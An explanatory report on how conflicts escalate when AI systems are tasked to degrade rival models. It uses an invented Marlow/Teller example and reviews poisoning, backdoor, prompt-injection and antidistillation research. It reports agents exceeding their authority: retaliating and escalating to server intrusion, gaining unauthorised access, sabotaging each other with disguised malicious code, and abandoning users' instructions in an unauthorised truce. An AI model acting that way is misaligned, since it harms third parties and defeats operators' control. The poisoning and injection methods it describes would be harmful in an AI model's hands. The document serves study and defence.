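# Escalation when AI systems are tasked to degrade rival AI systems

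## What the conflict is and what has to be judged

Degrading an AI system means making it less accurate, less reliable or unavailable, openly or in secret. States, companies and activists may have reasons to do this to a rival's system, and they can now hand much of the work to their own AI systems. The rival can also automate its defence and its responses. The worry is that the conflict will escalate, becoming more severe or wider in scope, whether or not anyone intended it.

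In an invented example, two companies, Marlow and Teller, sell competing models that answer shoppers' questions for online stores. On a Friday evening Marlow launches a retrained model, and its share of correct answers falls from 94% to 88%. Marlow's automated defence program, which is allowed to act alone, searches the logs. It finds that Teller's crawler, which collects web pages for training, has visited Marlow's sites far more than usual that month. The program concludes that Teller has tampered with Marlow's data, and starts serving the crawler pages with false product details. Early on Saturday Teller's own defence program detects the false pages, classes them as an attack and floods Marlow's service with requests until customers can barely use it. Marlow's program counts the slowdown as further evidence against Teller, and by Sunday it is looking for a way into Teller's servers.

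On Monday an engineer at Marlow discovered that a supplier had changed the format of its product lists, so the new model had learned from garbled text. Teller's crawler had been busy because Teller was preparing a new product. Nobody at either company had decided to start a fight, and the people who designed the two programs would probably have described every step up to Sunday as defensive.

### Where an attack can enter

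A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers collect training data, such as text, images or records of past cases, and use it to set the weights in a training run, a long computation that often occupies thousands of chips. The program repeatedly makes a prediction about a piece of the data, compares it with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next prediction more accurate. The developer then tests the model and puts it to use. People send it inputs and it computes outputs, usually with its weights fixed. Some models work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.

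The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning partly by whether they happen during training or during deployment, when the model is in use. It helps to distinguish four routes of attack when judging a conflict.

In data poisoning, an attacker adds material to a model's training data so that the model misbehaves or performs worse. The harm may be general, or it may be a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

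Attackers can use inputs to disrupt a model that has finished training. An adversarial input is one designed to cause an error. The kind that matters most for agents is prompt injection, in which text the model reads acts as an instruction. These attacks don't change the model's weights, but an agent may do lasting harm elsewhere before anyone notices.

Someone who breaks into the servers, storage or accounts a model depends on can take it offline without knowing anything about machine learning. NIST leaves such attacks to conventional cybersecurity.

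An attacker can sabotage a training run by interfering with the code, settings or machines while it is running. The developer still pays for weeks of computing but gets a worse model, a late one or none.

Attacks also differ in the kind of harm they cause, whatever route they take. NIST distinguishes an availability breakdown, in which users cannot get timely and reliable service, from an integrity violation, in which the system keeps running but performs badly in a way that suits the attacker. Teller's flood of requests disrupted availability, and Marlow's customers would have noticed within minutes. Marlow's false product details threatened the integrity of a model that Teller had not yet trained. If Teller had missed them, the model's errors might have surfaced months later, with little to connect them to that weekend.

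### What escalation means

Most of the vocabulary comes from older work on war and on computer attacks. Herbert Lin's *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012) defines escalation as a change from a lower level of conflict to a higher one, in intensity, scope or both. When Marlow's program moves from false pages to server break-ins, the intensity rises. If Teller's program had also flooded the stores that use Marlow's model, or the cloud company that hosts it, the scope would have widened even if no act was harsher than the last.

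Intended escalation has a purpose, which in Lin's examples is gaining an advantage, striking first, avoiding defeat, sending a signal or punishing an earlier act. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately does something it considers mild and the other side sees it as a serious step up. The false pages are an example, because Marlow regards them as a countermeasure against a hostile crawler and Teller regards them as an unprovoked attempt at poisoning. Lin also describes accidents, in which an operation has effects nobody ordered, and catalytic escalation, in which a third party provokes two others into fighting, for instance by making its own attack look like the work of one of them.

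The distinction affects how escalation can be prevented. A threat of punishment may deter a rival who is considering an escalatory step, but it does not help if the rival does not recognise the step as escalatory. In that case the rival needs information, preferably beforehand.

Defence is a likely source of misunderstanding. Lin defines active defence as disabling an attack in progress or inflicting losses on the attacker, and whoever is on the receiving end may well see that as an offensive act. Lin also notes that spying uses the same access and weaknesses as a destructive attack, so the target often cannot tell which it has found. Crawling public web pages is much milder than spying, but Marlow's program made a similar error when it treated data collection as an attack.

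An escalation ladder is a list of hostile acts ordered from mildest to most severe. The American strategist Herman Kahn published one with 44 rungs in 1965, more than half of them involving nuclear weapons. A ladder for AI rivals might begin with blocking a crawler and move up through false data, traffic flooding and intrusion to physical damage at a data centre. Drawing one up forces people to say in advance which acts they would treat as worse. It can also mislead them, because the rival may have a different list. Two reasonable security teams could disagree about whether poisoning a dataset, which could spoil a model for months, is worse than causing a day's outage, and they would discover the disagreement only after one of them had acted.

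Tit-for-tat is the rule of answering each hostile or cooperative act in kind. Part of its appeal is that it is simple enough to write into software, but it depends on judging accurately what the other side did. Lin notes that a commensurate reply to a computer attack requires knowing how large the attack was, which can stay uncertain for a considerable time. Leaders under pressure to do something may then assume the worst. If both sides apply tit-for-tat to worst-case estimates, each will tend to retaliate with more force than it received.

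### Who might set the task

A state might want to make an opponent's military or surveillance models unreliable, or to delay a project it fears. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States are also adopting tools for sabotage. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises to promote AI agents for both network defence and disruption. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* (2026) describes this as a shift toward using autonomous agents offensively.

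Companies have narrower aims: to protect a product, to stop a competitor from copying it, or perhaps to make the competitor's product look bad. They also answer to courts. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) explains that US law has long barred companies from "hacking back" at intruders. A presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 loosens this ban by directing the government to authorise vetted companies to carry out surveillance and disruptive operations, under federal oversight, against suspected foreign criminal hacking groups. A commercial rival is not such a group, so the memorandum would not protect Marlow. But the programme could leave more private firms with offensive tools and staff who are used to them, and it is less clear that a foreign competitor accused of hacking would fall outside its scope.

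Activists might object to a particular use of AI, or to companies training models on artists' work without permission. Publicity generally helps them, whereas it would embarrass a state or a company. The closest precedents are the hacktivists whom Lin discusses, private citizens who attack another country's computers on their own initiative. After a US reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, hackers in each country attacked the other's websites, mostly defacing them or knocking them offline. The government of the attacked country may suspect that the other government backs the hackers, and that government's efforts to restrain them may look insincere. The hackers may also continue after the two governments have agreed to stop.

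Each side's aims therefore affect how an exchange can end. Marlow would probably settle for a working service and an apology, whereas a state that wants to hold back a rival's model for a year gains nothing by stopping after a week.

### What has happened and what is still a projection

The parts of such a conflict are publicly documented. According to NIST, researchers and attackers have demonstrated attacks on machine learning under real-world conditions. AI agents have also broken into organisations that had nothing to do with their task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests, and Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on another AI company, Hugging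 Face. People have also deliberately used AI agents for attacks. In an espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group directed Anthropic's coding agent at roughly thirty targets and automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation, according to Just Security. The group had no reported aim of degrading anyone's AI.

Defense is also being automated. PYMNTS's *AI vs AI* (2026), a trade-press account, describes attacking and defending systems that run through whole cycles before an analyst checks the dashboard. The defenders in that account isolate affected workflows and repair weaknesses. They do not retaliate, and it was retaliation that caused the trouble between Marlow and Teller.

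As far as public sources show, a sustained automated exchange in which two rivals' AI systems are each tasked with degrading the other is still a projection. One may have happened without becoming public, because a victim of covert degradation may not know of it or may prefer to keep quiet.

The nearest thing to a counterexample is an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Researchers told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Over four hours, they came to treat one another's interference as deliberate and began to sabotage one another. They started by disabling accounts and shutting down competing processes, and escalated to planting malicious code disguised as another agent's work. The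 researchers ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end at all.

These agents did not work for rival organisations, and nobody had asked them to harm anything, although Anthropic says that behaviour in real deployment inspired the test. The test is still useful evidence that clashing instructions alone can make agents hostile to each other. The truces are harder to apply to an agent whose whole task is to degrade a rival, because it cannot make peace without abandoning that task. Some of the truces were also a problem in themselves. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. The operator had not authorised such a settlement,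 though they may be glad of it.

Speed is the other reason to take the projection seriously. Decades of hacking between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, and Just Security attributes this partly to human operators who calibrated each operation and could pause or abort it. The article warns that autonomous agents could make inadvertent escalation harder to contain by operating more often, moving faster and failing in less familiar ways, though it does not predict that they will overturn that record.

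### Six judgements

Anyone managing an exchange like the one between Marlow and Teller should first establish what got worse, by how much, for which users, and whether it will last. A fall of six percentage points in correct answers might mean slightly worse replies everywhere or a complete failure on one supplier's products, and the two need different repairs.

The next thing to judge is what caused the damage. Models get worse for many reasons, most of them mundane. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists maliciously modified data alongside data drift, in which the data a model encounters gradually changes without malice. Marlow's program skipped this judgement and attributed the damage to someone without first considering its cause.

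If the cause was sabotage, the third thing to judge is attribution, meaning who was responsible and how confident we can be in that conclusion. A wrong attribution is worse than none because it draws an uninvolved party into the conflict.

Another thing to judge is feedback, meaning whether a reply will end the exchange or provoke a stronger attack. Loop gain measures this as the strength of an attack after one full round of reply and counter-reply, divided by its strength at the start. The exchange dies away if the loop gain is 0.5, but if it is 1.5, the attack is more than seven times its original strength after five rounds.

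The fifth judgement, delegation, is about which of these steps a machine may take without a person. Blocking a crawler for an hour is easy to undo, but feeding false data to a competitor is hard to undo because the data may already have gone into a model. The sixth, policy, is about how to treat a rival over months and years, including what to threaten, what to tolerate and what to tell the rival in advance.

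Each judgement draws on the ones before it, but the questions do not come up in that order. Marlow settled the question of delegation when it gave its program permission to act alone, well before there was any damage to assess.

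## Judging the damage from poisoned data and adversarial inputs

The six-point drop in Marlow's accuracy was a clue to what had happened. An attacker may want to lower a model's overall quality, plant a backdoor, or cause errors in a model already in use. Each aim requires different access, and its effects appear in different places.

To lower a model's general quality, an attacker has to get a large amount of bad material into the training data before training. Ordinary tests reveal the damage but can't distinguish it from an honest mistake in preparing the data. A backdoor takes much less material and is meant to let the model pass its tests, so there is little sign of it until the trigger appears. An attacker can also cause errors in a model already in use, without access to its training, by placing material where the model will process it, such as on a web page it will look up. The effect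 is immediate and usually ends when the material is removed.

A rival who had planted a backdoor would have wanted Marlow's score to stay at 94%, so a backdoor is an unlikely cause of the fall. Teller's crawler could not have caused it, because a crawler only copies pages.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

Earlier poisoning experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models got more text, normally about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random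 through that text to create a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish when a trigger was present.

The study measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when a text looks improbable word by word. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably broken writing. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models were not protected by having seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

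| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, in tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed to fill 0.1% of the text | about 7,000 | about 155,000 |

Size doesn't protect a larger model from poisoning, because the attacker needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. The larger model is probably easier to poison, since the same 250 documents are hidden among 22 times as much text, collected from more places. If the attacker instead needed a fixed 0.1% of the data, the larger model would be about 22 times harder to poison, and a developer could treat size as protection.

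The result is limited because 13 billion parameters is small for a current model and gibberish is about the simplest misbehaviour an attacker could plant. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour takes more documents.

The researchers also tested whether further training on clean data removes a backdoor, using different models and backdoors. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, they planted a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. At least 1,700 more training steps on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Clean fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, was more effective. Training on 100,000 clean examples almost entirely removed a backdoor, learned from poisoned fine-tuning data, that made one model comply with harmful requests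 when a trigger was present. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, about a hundred examples cut the success rate of a language-switching backdoor to below 30%. However, those examples specifically trained the model not to switch languages, which a real defender could do only after guessing what the backdoor did.

### Whether poison gets in and stays in

These experiments began with the poison already in the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much would get there if outsiders posted it in the comment sections of other people's websites. It simulates the text's passage through a web crawl and the filters used to build Dolma 3, a published training dataset, without posting anything on a live site.

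About 3.4% of the crawled pages had comments. The software that extracts a page's text kept the planted comment 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for length, repetition, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives 0.13%, or roughly one attempt in 750.

To get 250 documents into the training data at that rate, an attacker would have to try posting to about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The attack would be conspicuous, because more than 6,000 public pages would carry the planted text. The true rate could also be lower, because some sites block automated posting in ways that aren't visible in a crawled copy, and other developers filter differently.

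Graf and colleagues then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, as a commercial rival might want. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of this slant, and less of it remained in larger models. The largest model's 19-point gap shrank to less than 3 points, while about 7 points remained in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters.

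Backdoors in agents show the reverse pattern. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, a small part of which was poisoned. They then trained each model, without any poisoned data, to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The models imitated good examples, learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would let an outsider run programs on the user's machine.

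With 0.1% of the text poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger. The mid-sized agent did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. This is a fair measure of danger when an attacker needs to succeed only once, but it overstates how often a single request would produce the command. These three figures are for a trigger that appears in the victim's normal work. For a trigger that the attacker must place where the agent will read it, the largest agent's figure was 10.5%.

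Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses with the harder trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, and it never did so on the same tasks without the trigger. The effect therefore looks real, but the 1.4% figure comes from one training run, and the rate was lower, at 0.8%, in a run with twenty times as much poison. The finding that 250 documents can make a model produce gibberish does not show that 250 are enough for a dependable backdoor in an agent.

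It is not settled why size helps in one case and hurts in the other. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. It may also matter that a preference between two companies affects answers to ordinary questions, so clean training can overwrite it, whereas clean training never includes the trigger.

Routine tests would not have exposed these agents. Before fine-tuning, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. General benchmark scores are therefore not evidence of whether a model has a backdoor.

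### How general quality falls as poison increases

For general quality, the share of poisoned data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned and clean models in matched pairs, with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and compared them on clean text. They write ε for the poisoned share of the training tokens and Δ for the relative rise in perplexity:

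Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

In their measurements, the damage Δ roughly follows a power law in the amount of poison ε, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, with C and a fitted to the data. A defender can use the exponent a to estimate how much partial cleaning will help. If a filter removes nine-tenths of the poison, the damage falls to a hundredth of what it was when a is 2, a tenth when a is 1, and about a third when a is 0.5.

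The values of a that Halder and colleagues fitted were not whole numbers, and they drifted with model size and over the course of training. This differs from the value of 2 that a simple argument gives. Training on clean data brings the weights to a point where the error is lowest, like the bottom of a bowl. A little poison shifts the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom the error rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that this generally holds as long as the error changes smoothly with the weights and the bowl has no flat directions.

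The proposed explanation is that rare examples carry much of the useful information in the data. A learner can cap the influence of any extreme example at some level τ, and lowering the cap limits the effect of poison but discards more of that information. In this theory, as the cap rises, the error from lost information shrinks as τ^(−β) and the error from poison grows as ε·τ^γ, where β and γ depend on the data. The two errors are equal when τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)), where each is ε^(β/(β+γ)). The damage scales as the square of this error, so a = 2β/(β+γ), which is less than 2 and need not be a whole number.

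Halder and colleagues also solve a simplified model exactly. For one setting of how common extreme examples are, the exponent is 1 when clean data is plentiful. It drops to 0.5 when each feature appears in only a handful of examples, because a single poisoned example can then outweigh the clean ones. The idea that real language models work this way is still a hypothesis, and the researchers warn that the law may not extend to very small amounts of poison.

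Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do because they wanted to degrade the model overall. Filling 1% of the training text of a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 1.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. That number grows in proportion to the training set, while the number needed for a backdoor stays at 250. Poisoning that causes a general decline should therefore leave a lot of poison to find, so if a search turns up only a few suspicious pages, a fault in the developer's own process is more likely.

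Narrow subjects are an exception. A shop's own page may be nearly the only source on one of its products, so Marlow's false pages could have spoiled Teller's answers about those products without changing its overall score. Breaking the test results down by topic or supplier would reveal such damage, and would also have led Marlow straight to its garbled product lists.

### Poison Fountain

The clearest public attempt to make AI models worse in general is a campaign called Poison Fountain. It urges website owners to steer AI crawlers towards corrupted data, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. The campaign's statement of purpose opens by agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who warns of the technology's dangers. A reader in a Hacker News discussion of *Poison Fountain* took the message to be that AI is a threat and the campaign is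 how to push back.

It is not clear who runs the campaign. Futurism wrote that its members work for major US AI companies, but it was relaying a report in The Register, which relied on its own source. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the campaign from outside, describes a web service run by its developer. That developer wrote more than half of the posts with a known author in the campaign's Reddit forum. About 40% of the threads there contained a claim that the poison works, and 16% contained some scepticism.

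The campaign has an effect only if its output is wrong, crawlers collect it, filters let it through and a model learns from it. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and checked a sample of 322 by hand. They found at least one defect, such as an invented fact or code with broken logic, in 68% of the sample and found none in the rest.

Crawlers have collected very few of the service's pages, as far as public records show. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use to build their training data, stored 14 pages from the service in the first half of 2026. All of them came from the service developer's own site, and Common Crawl had no record of the one independent deployment the researchers checked. Each monthly crawl holds roughly 2 billion items, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). AI companies do not publish what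 their own crawlers collect, so their intake could be larger.

Filters would stop little of Poison Fountain's code. A public filtering pipeline passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The comparison assumes that someone had uploaded the Poison Fountain code to such a site. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose got through, depending on the pipeline.

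Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a released training dataset, and found one page from Nepenthes, an anti-AI tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The search could not have found pages from Poison Fountain, because FineWeb stops at June 2025 and the service started around the end of that year.

Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain affects a model. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on its output, and there is reason to doubt that the present volume could do much. SC Media reports that the campaign was inspired by research on how practical poisoning is, even in small amounts. But the small counts in that research are for backdoors, in which every poisoned document teaches the same association. Poison Fountain produces many different errors, so it would presumably have to work by lowering general quality, and 14 pages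 is far too few for that.

If the volume of poisoned data grew, it might harm the wrong developers. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage. DFRLab describes Common Crawl as the backbone of training data, particularly for models built outside the leading labs, and the developers of those models are hardly the campaign's main target.

### Misleading a model that is already in use

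*Poisoning AI Training Data*, by Schneier, quotes a journalist who put up a web page ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. The page was entirely made up, and leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Despite Schneier's title, the speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through a live web search, since a new training run takes far longer. Deleting the page or blocking it from search fixes the problem in that case, but not if a model learned the falsehood in training.

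Early research on adversarial inputs studied image classifiers. As Halder and colleagues recount, Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that changes to an input too small for a person to notice could greatly change a model's prediction. Later researchers offered several explanations, one being that models rely on patterns that help predict the right answer but that people don't perceive, so an attacker can alter a pattern without visibly changing the picture. The damage in such cases was one wrong answer to one input.

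Prompt injection can do more harm because an agent acts on what it reads. An agent asked to summarise a web page receives the user's request and the page together as text. It has learned to treat them differently, but nothing guarantees that it will. If it follows instructions planted in the page, the damage depends on its permissions. An agent that can only write summaries will write a bad one, while an agent with access to a company's files might delete them.

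Developers train their models to ignore injected instructions and screen what the models read. Success rates from tests of these defences are easy to misread because they depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An automated rival could try far more often and adjust after each failure.

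Hu and colleagues' results for the harder trigger show how data poisoning and adversarial inputs can overlap. The trigger reached the agent inside material attached to an innocent request, as a prompt injection would. The largest poisoned agent issued the harmful command within 32 tries on 10.5% of prompts, counting commands that a safeguard might later have blocked. Models trained without the poisoned data read the same material and never issued the command. So when an agent misbehaves after reading a text, the text may be only part of the cause. An easy check is to give the same text to an independently trained model. If that model behaves normally, the first model's training data is worth examining.

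### What defenders can do, and what it costs

Filtering the training data works much better against general degradation than against backdoors. Suppose a rival gets 25,000 poisoned documents into a crawl and a filter catches 99% of them. Any effect on general quality will nearly vanish, but 250 documents will remain, which was enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing filters check a document's format and not whether its content is correct. A rule about how many words contain letters accounted for most of the Poison Fountain prose that the filters removed, but it removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. Stricter rules of this sort would discard good data. Checking the content is hard to do at scale. When six language models labeled the defects in Poison Fountain's output, they agreed with the human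 labels far less than the humans agreed with one another, and people can't read billions of pages.

Some developers have a model rewrite their training text, which also acts as a kind of filter. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed crude poison, such as the kind that produces gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

A record of where each document came from, called its provenance, lets a developer exclude sites known to serve poison without having to judge the content. Activists announce some of these sites. Zhang and colleagues found anti-AI tools' output in Common Crawl from three sites that people had named on Reddit. But 88.5% of the output they found there came from two other sites, run by the developer of a crawler trap called Iocaine. No post in their data had disclosed those two, so a list built from announcements alone would have missed most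 of the output. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to see what outsiders have added. Dropping comments and little-known sites loses a good deal of ordinary human writing, especially in languages with little text online, where Graf and colleagues also expect poison to be easiest to spread.

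Keeping the crawl records also matters for a later investigation, because Poison Fountain generates new text for every request and a developer cannot find it by searching for copies of a known page. DFRLab used a different test on articles from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian news sites. It gave a model without fine-tuning the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model could supply the rest. A model that can do this has almost certainly seen the article, though a model that fails may still have learned from it.

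A developer who suspects poison in a finished model can train it further on clean data. This costs far less than retraining from scratch, and it weakened several of the backdoors described above, but the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents survived a full course of clean training. Retraining from scratch is more thorough, but the developer has to pay for the whole training run again and delay the product, perhaps by months. It also fails if the poison is still in the data, so the developer must first find the poison or discard everything from the suspect sources.

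The remaining defence is to limit what an agent can do. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments with few permissions, screening their commands, and asking a person to confirm the risky ones. This works whether the bad command came from a backdoor or a web page, because either way the agent has to act before it does any harm. But the limits make the agent slower and less useful, and people who confirm hundreds of harmless commands a day may stop reading them. The limits also don't help when a model only gives answers, because the wrong answer is itself the harm, as when a shopper asks Marlow's model about a kettle and gets the wrong wattage.

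## Judging attempts to copy a model and to spoil the copy

If Teller had wanted Marlow's model and not just its web pages, it could have signed up as a customer, asked the model a few million questions and trained its own model on the answers. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling someone else's model without permission is disputed.

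Distillation does not degrade the teacher model, but the response to it can degrade the student. A developer who suspects copying may block the accounts involved, or may alter the model's answers so that a student trained on them performs worse. Altering the answers is data poisoning, and the developer can do it within its own product.

### What a rival gains from copying

Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. These traces make good training material because they show a student model how to reach an answer. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on mathematics problems. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, averaged 13.5% on three tests after distillation alone, 14.7% after reinforcement learning alone, and 21.5% after distillation followed by reinforcement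 learning. Distillation seems to widen the range of problems the student can solve occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more reliably.

The gain from distillation varies a lot. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, an even smaller model from Alibaba, adding distillation to reinforcement learning raised the average only from 40.3% to 41.6%. A copy can also be worth making even if it is weaker than the original. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, says that copiers do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models but can sell something similar for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

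### The accusations and the replies

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used OpenAI's models to train a competing one. DeepSeek's reply is the best documented of any accused company's. Javaheri and colleagues describe the 2025 allegations as rebutted, citing a paper in *Nature* by DeepSeek's own researchers and a news article in the same journal.

More accusations followed in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also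 says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it made these attributions with high confidence, using internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It does not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. There is also no agreement on what counts as wrongdoing. In its report on the allegations, Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

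The US government then took up the complaint. On 23 April 2026 Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic said the same month that it had disrupted distillation by seven China-based labs and called an operation linked to Alibaba the largest, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

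Several agencies repeating a claim do not independently confirm it if they all rely on the same companies' logs, and the extent of that reliance is not public. Qian, a commentator quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says such beliefs are shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

### Choosing words that teach badly

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one, and often several tokens would serve about equally well. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, use that freedom to pick tokens that remain plausible to a reader but are bad for a student to learn from. They give each candidate token x a score:

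score(x) = log p(x) ÷ τ + λ·Δ(x)

Here p(x) is the probability the teacher normally assigns to token x, and τ sets how random its choices are. Δ(x) estimates how much a student's error on a chosen task would rise after a small training step on x. The developer sets λ, the weight given to harming the student. The teacher draws each token with probability proportional to e raised to its score, so at λ = 0 it writes as usual.

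Computing Δ directly would take a separate training step and test for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues instead use a proxy, a small model that stands in for the rival's unknown student. They copy the proxy and shift the copy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task. For a small enough shift, Δ(x) is proportional to the difference between the log-probabilities that the worsened copy and the original give to x. The teacher therefore favours tokens that a slightly worse student would be more likely to write.

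The teacher in the experiments was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from Meta. The tasks came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set. At one setting, the teacher still got 70% of its answers right, while the student did worse than if it had never copied the teacher. Making the teacher's word choices more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

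Even 70% accuracy harms honest users. The same teacher scores about 89% on GSM8K without interference, so they would get roughly 30 wrong answers in a hundred instead of 11. The text also deteriorates quickly in the published samples. At 82% accuracy, the working was readable apart from oddities such as calling the girl in the problem "Stingy Betty". At about 71%, one answer about a painter's sales began by repeating the word "fiber" and saying that it was not designed for sales calculations, before giving the correct total.

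### Making the spoiling less obvious

Garbled text annoys customers and alerts the copier, who can throw it away. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), Hartman, Choraria and colleagues try to avoid both problems by letting the teacher finish its answer normally and then deleting sentences from its reasoning. They target sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning, starting with those that express doubt, make a plan or check earlier steps. The final answer does not change, so the teacher's score on MATH stayed at 54.7% however much they deleted. Students trained on the edited traces did worse, and more deletion generally hurt them more.

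Removing sentences makes the working worse for anyone who reads it. A language model rated the MATH traces for coherence, fluency and completeness. Untouched traces averaged 4.62, compared with 4.34 when up to five sentences were removed and 2.56 when up to thirty were. On GSM8K, where the traces are shorter, the score was 1.06 after removing up to thirty. Removal may also hide where the model had doubts, which a user checking an answer would particularly want to see.

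Perplexity can also reveal the method's edits. The edited text was closer in meaning to the original than the output of antidistillation sampling was at most settings on MATH, but its perplexity was higher. It was 1.24 times the normal level after the lightest deletion and 2.75 times after the heaviest.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, spoil copies by attaching a small module to an otherwise unchanged teacher. One training objective pushes the module to mislead a proxy student, and another keeps it close to the teacher's normal writing. Because the module is trained in advance, the developer needs no proxy while serving customers. A batch of answers took 31.5 seconds with the module, compared with 25.8 for the undefended teacher and 89.2 for antidistillation sampling.

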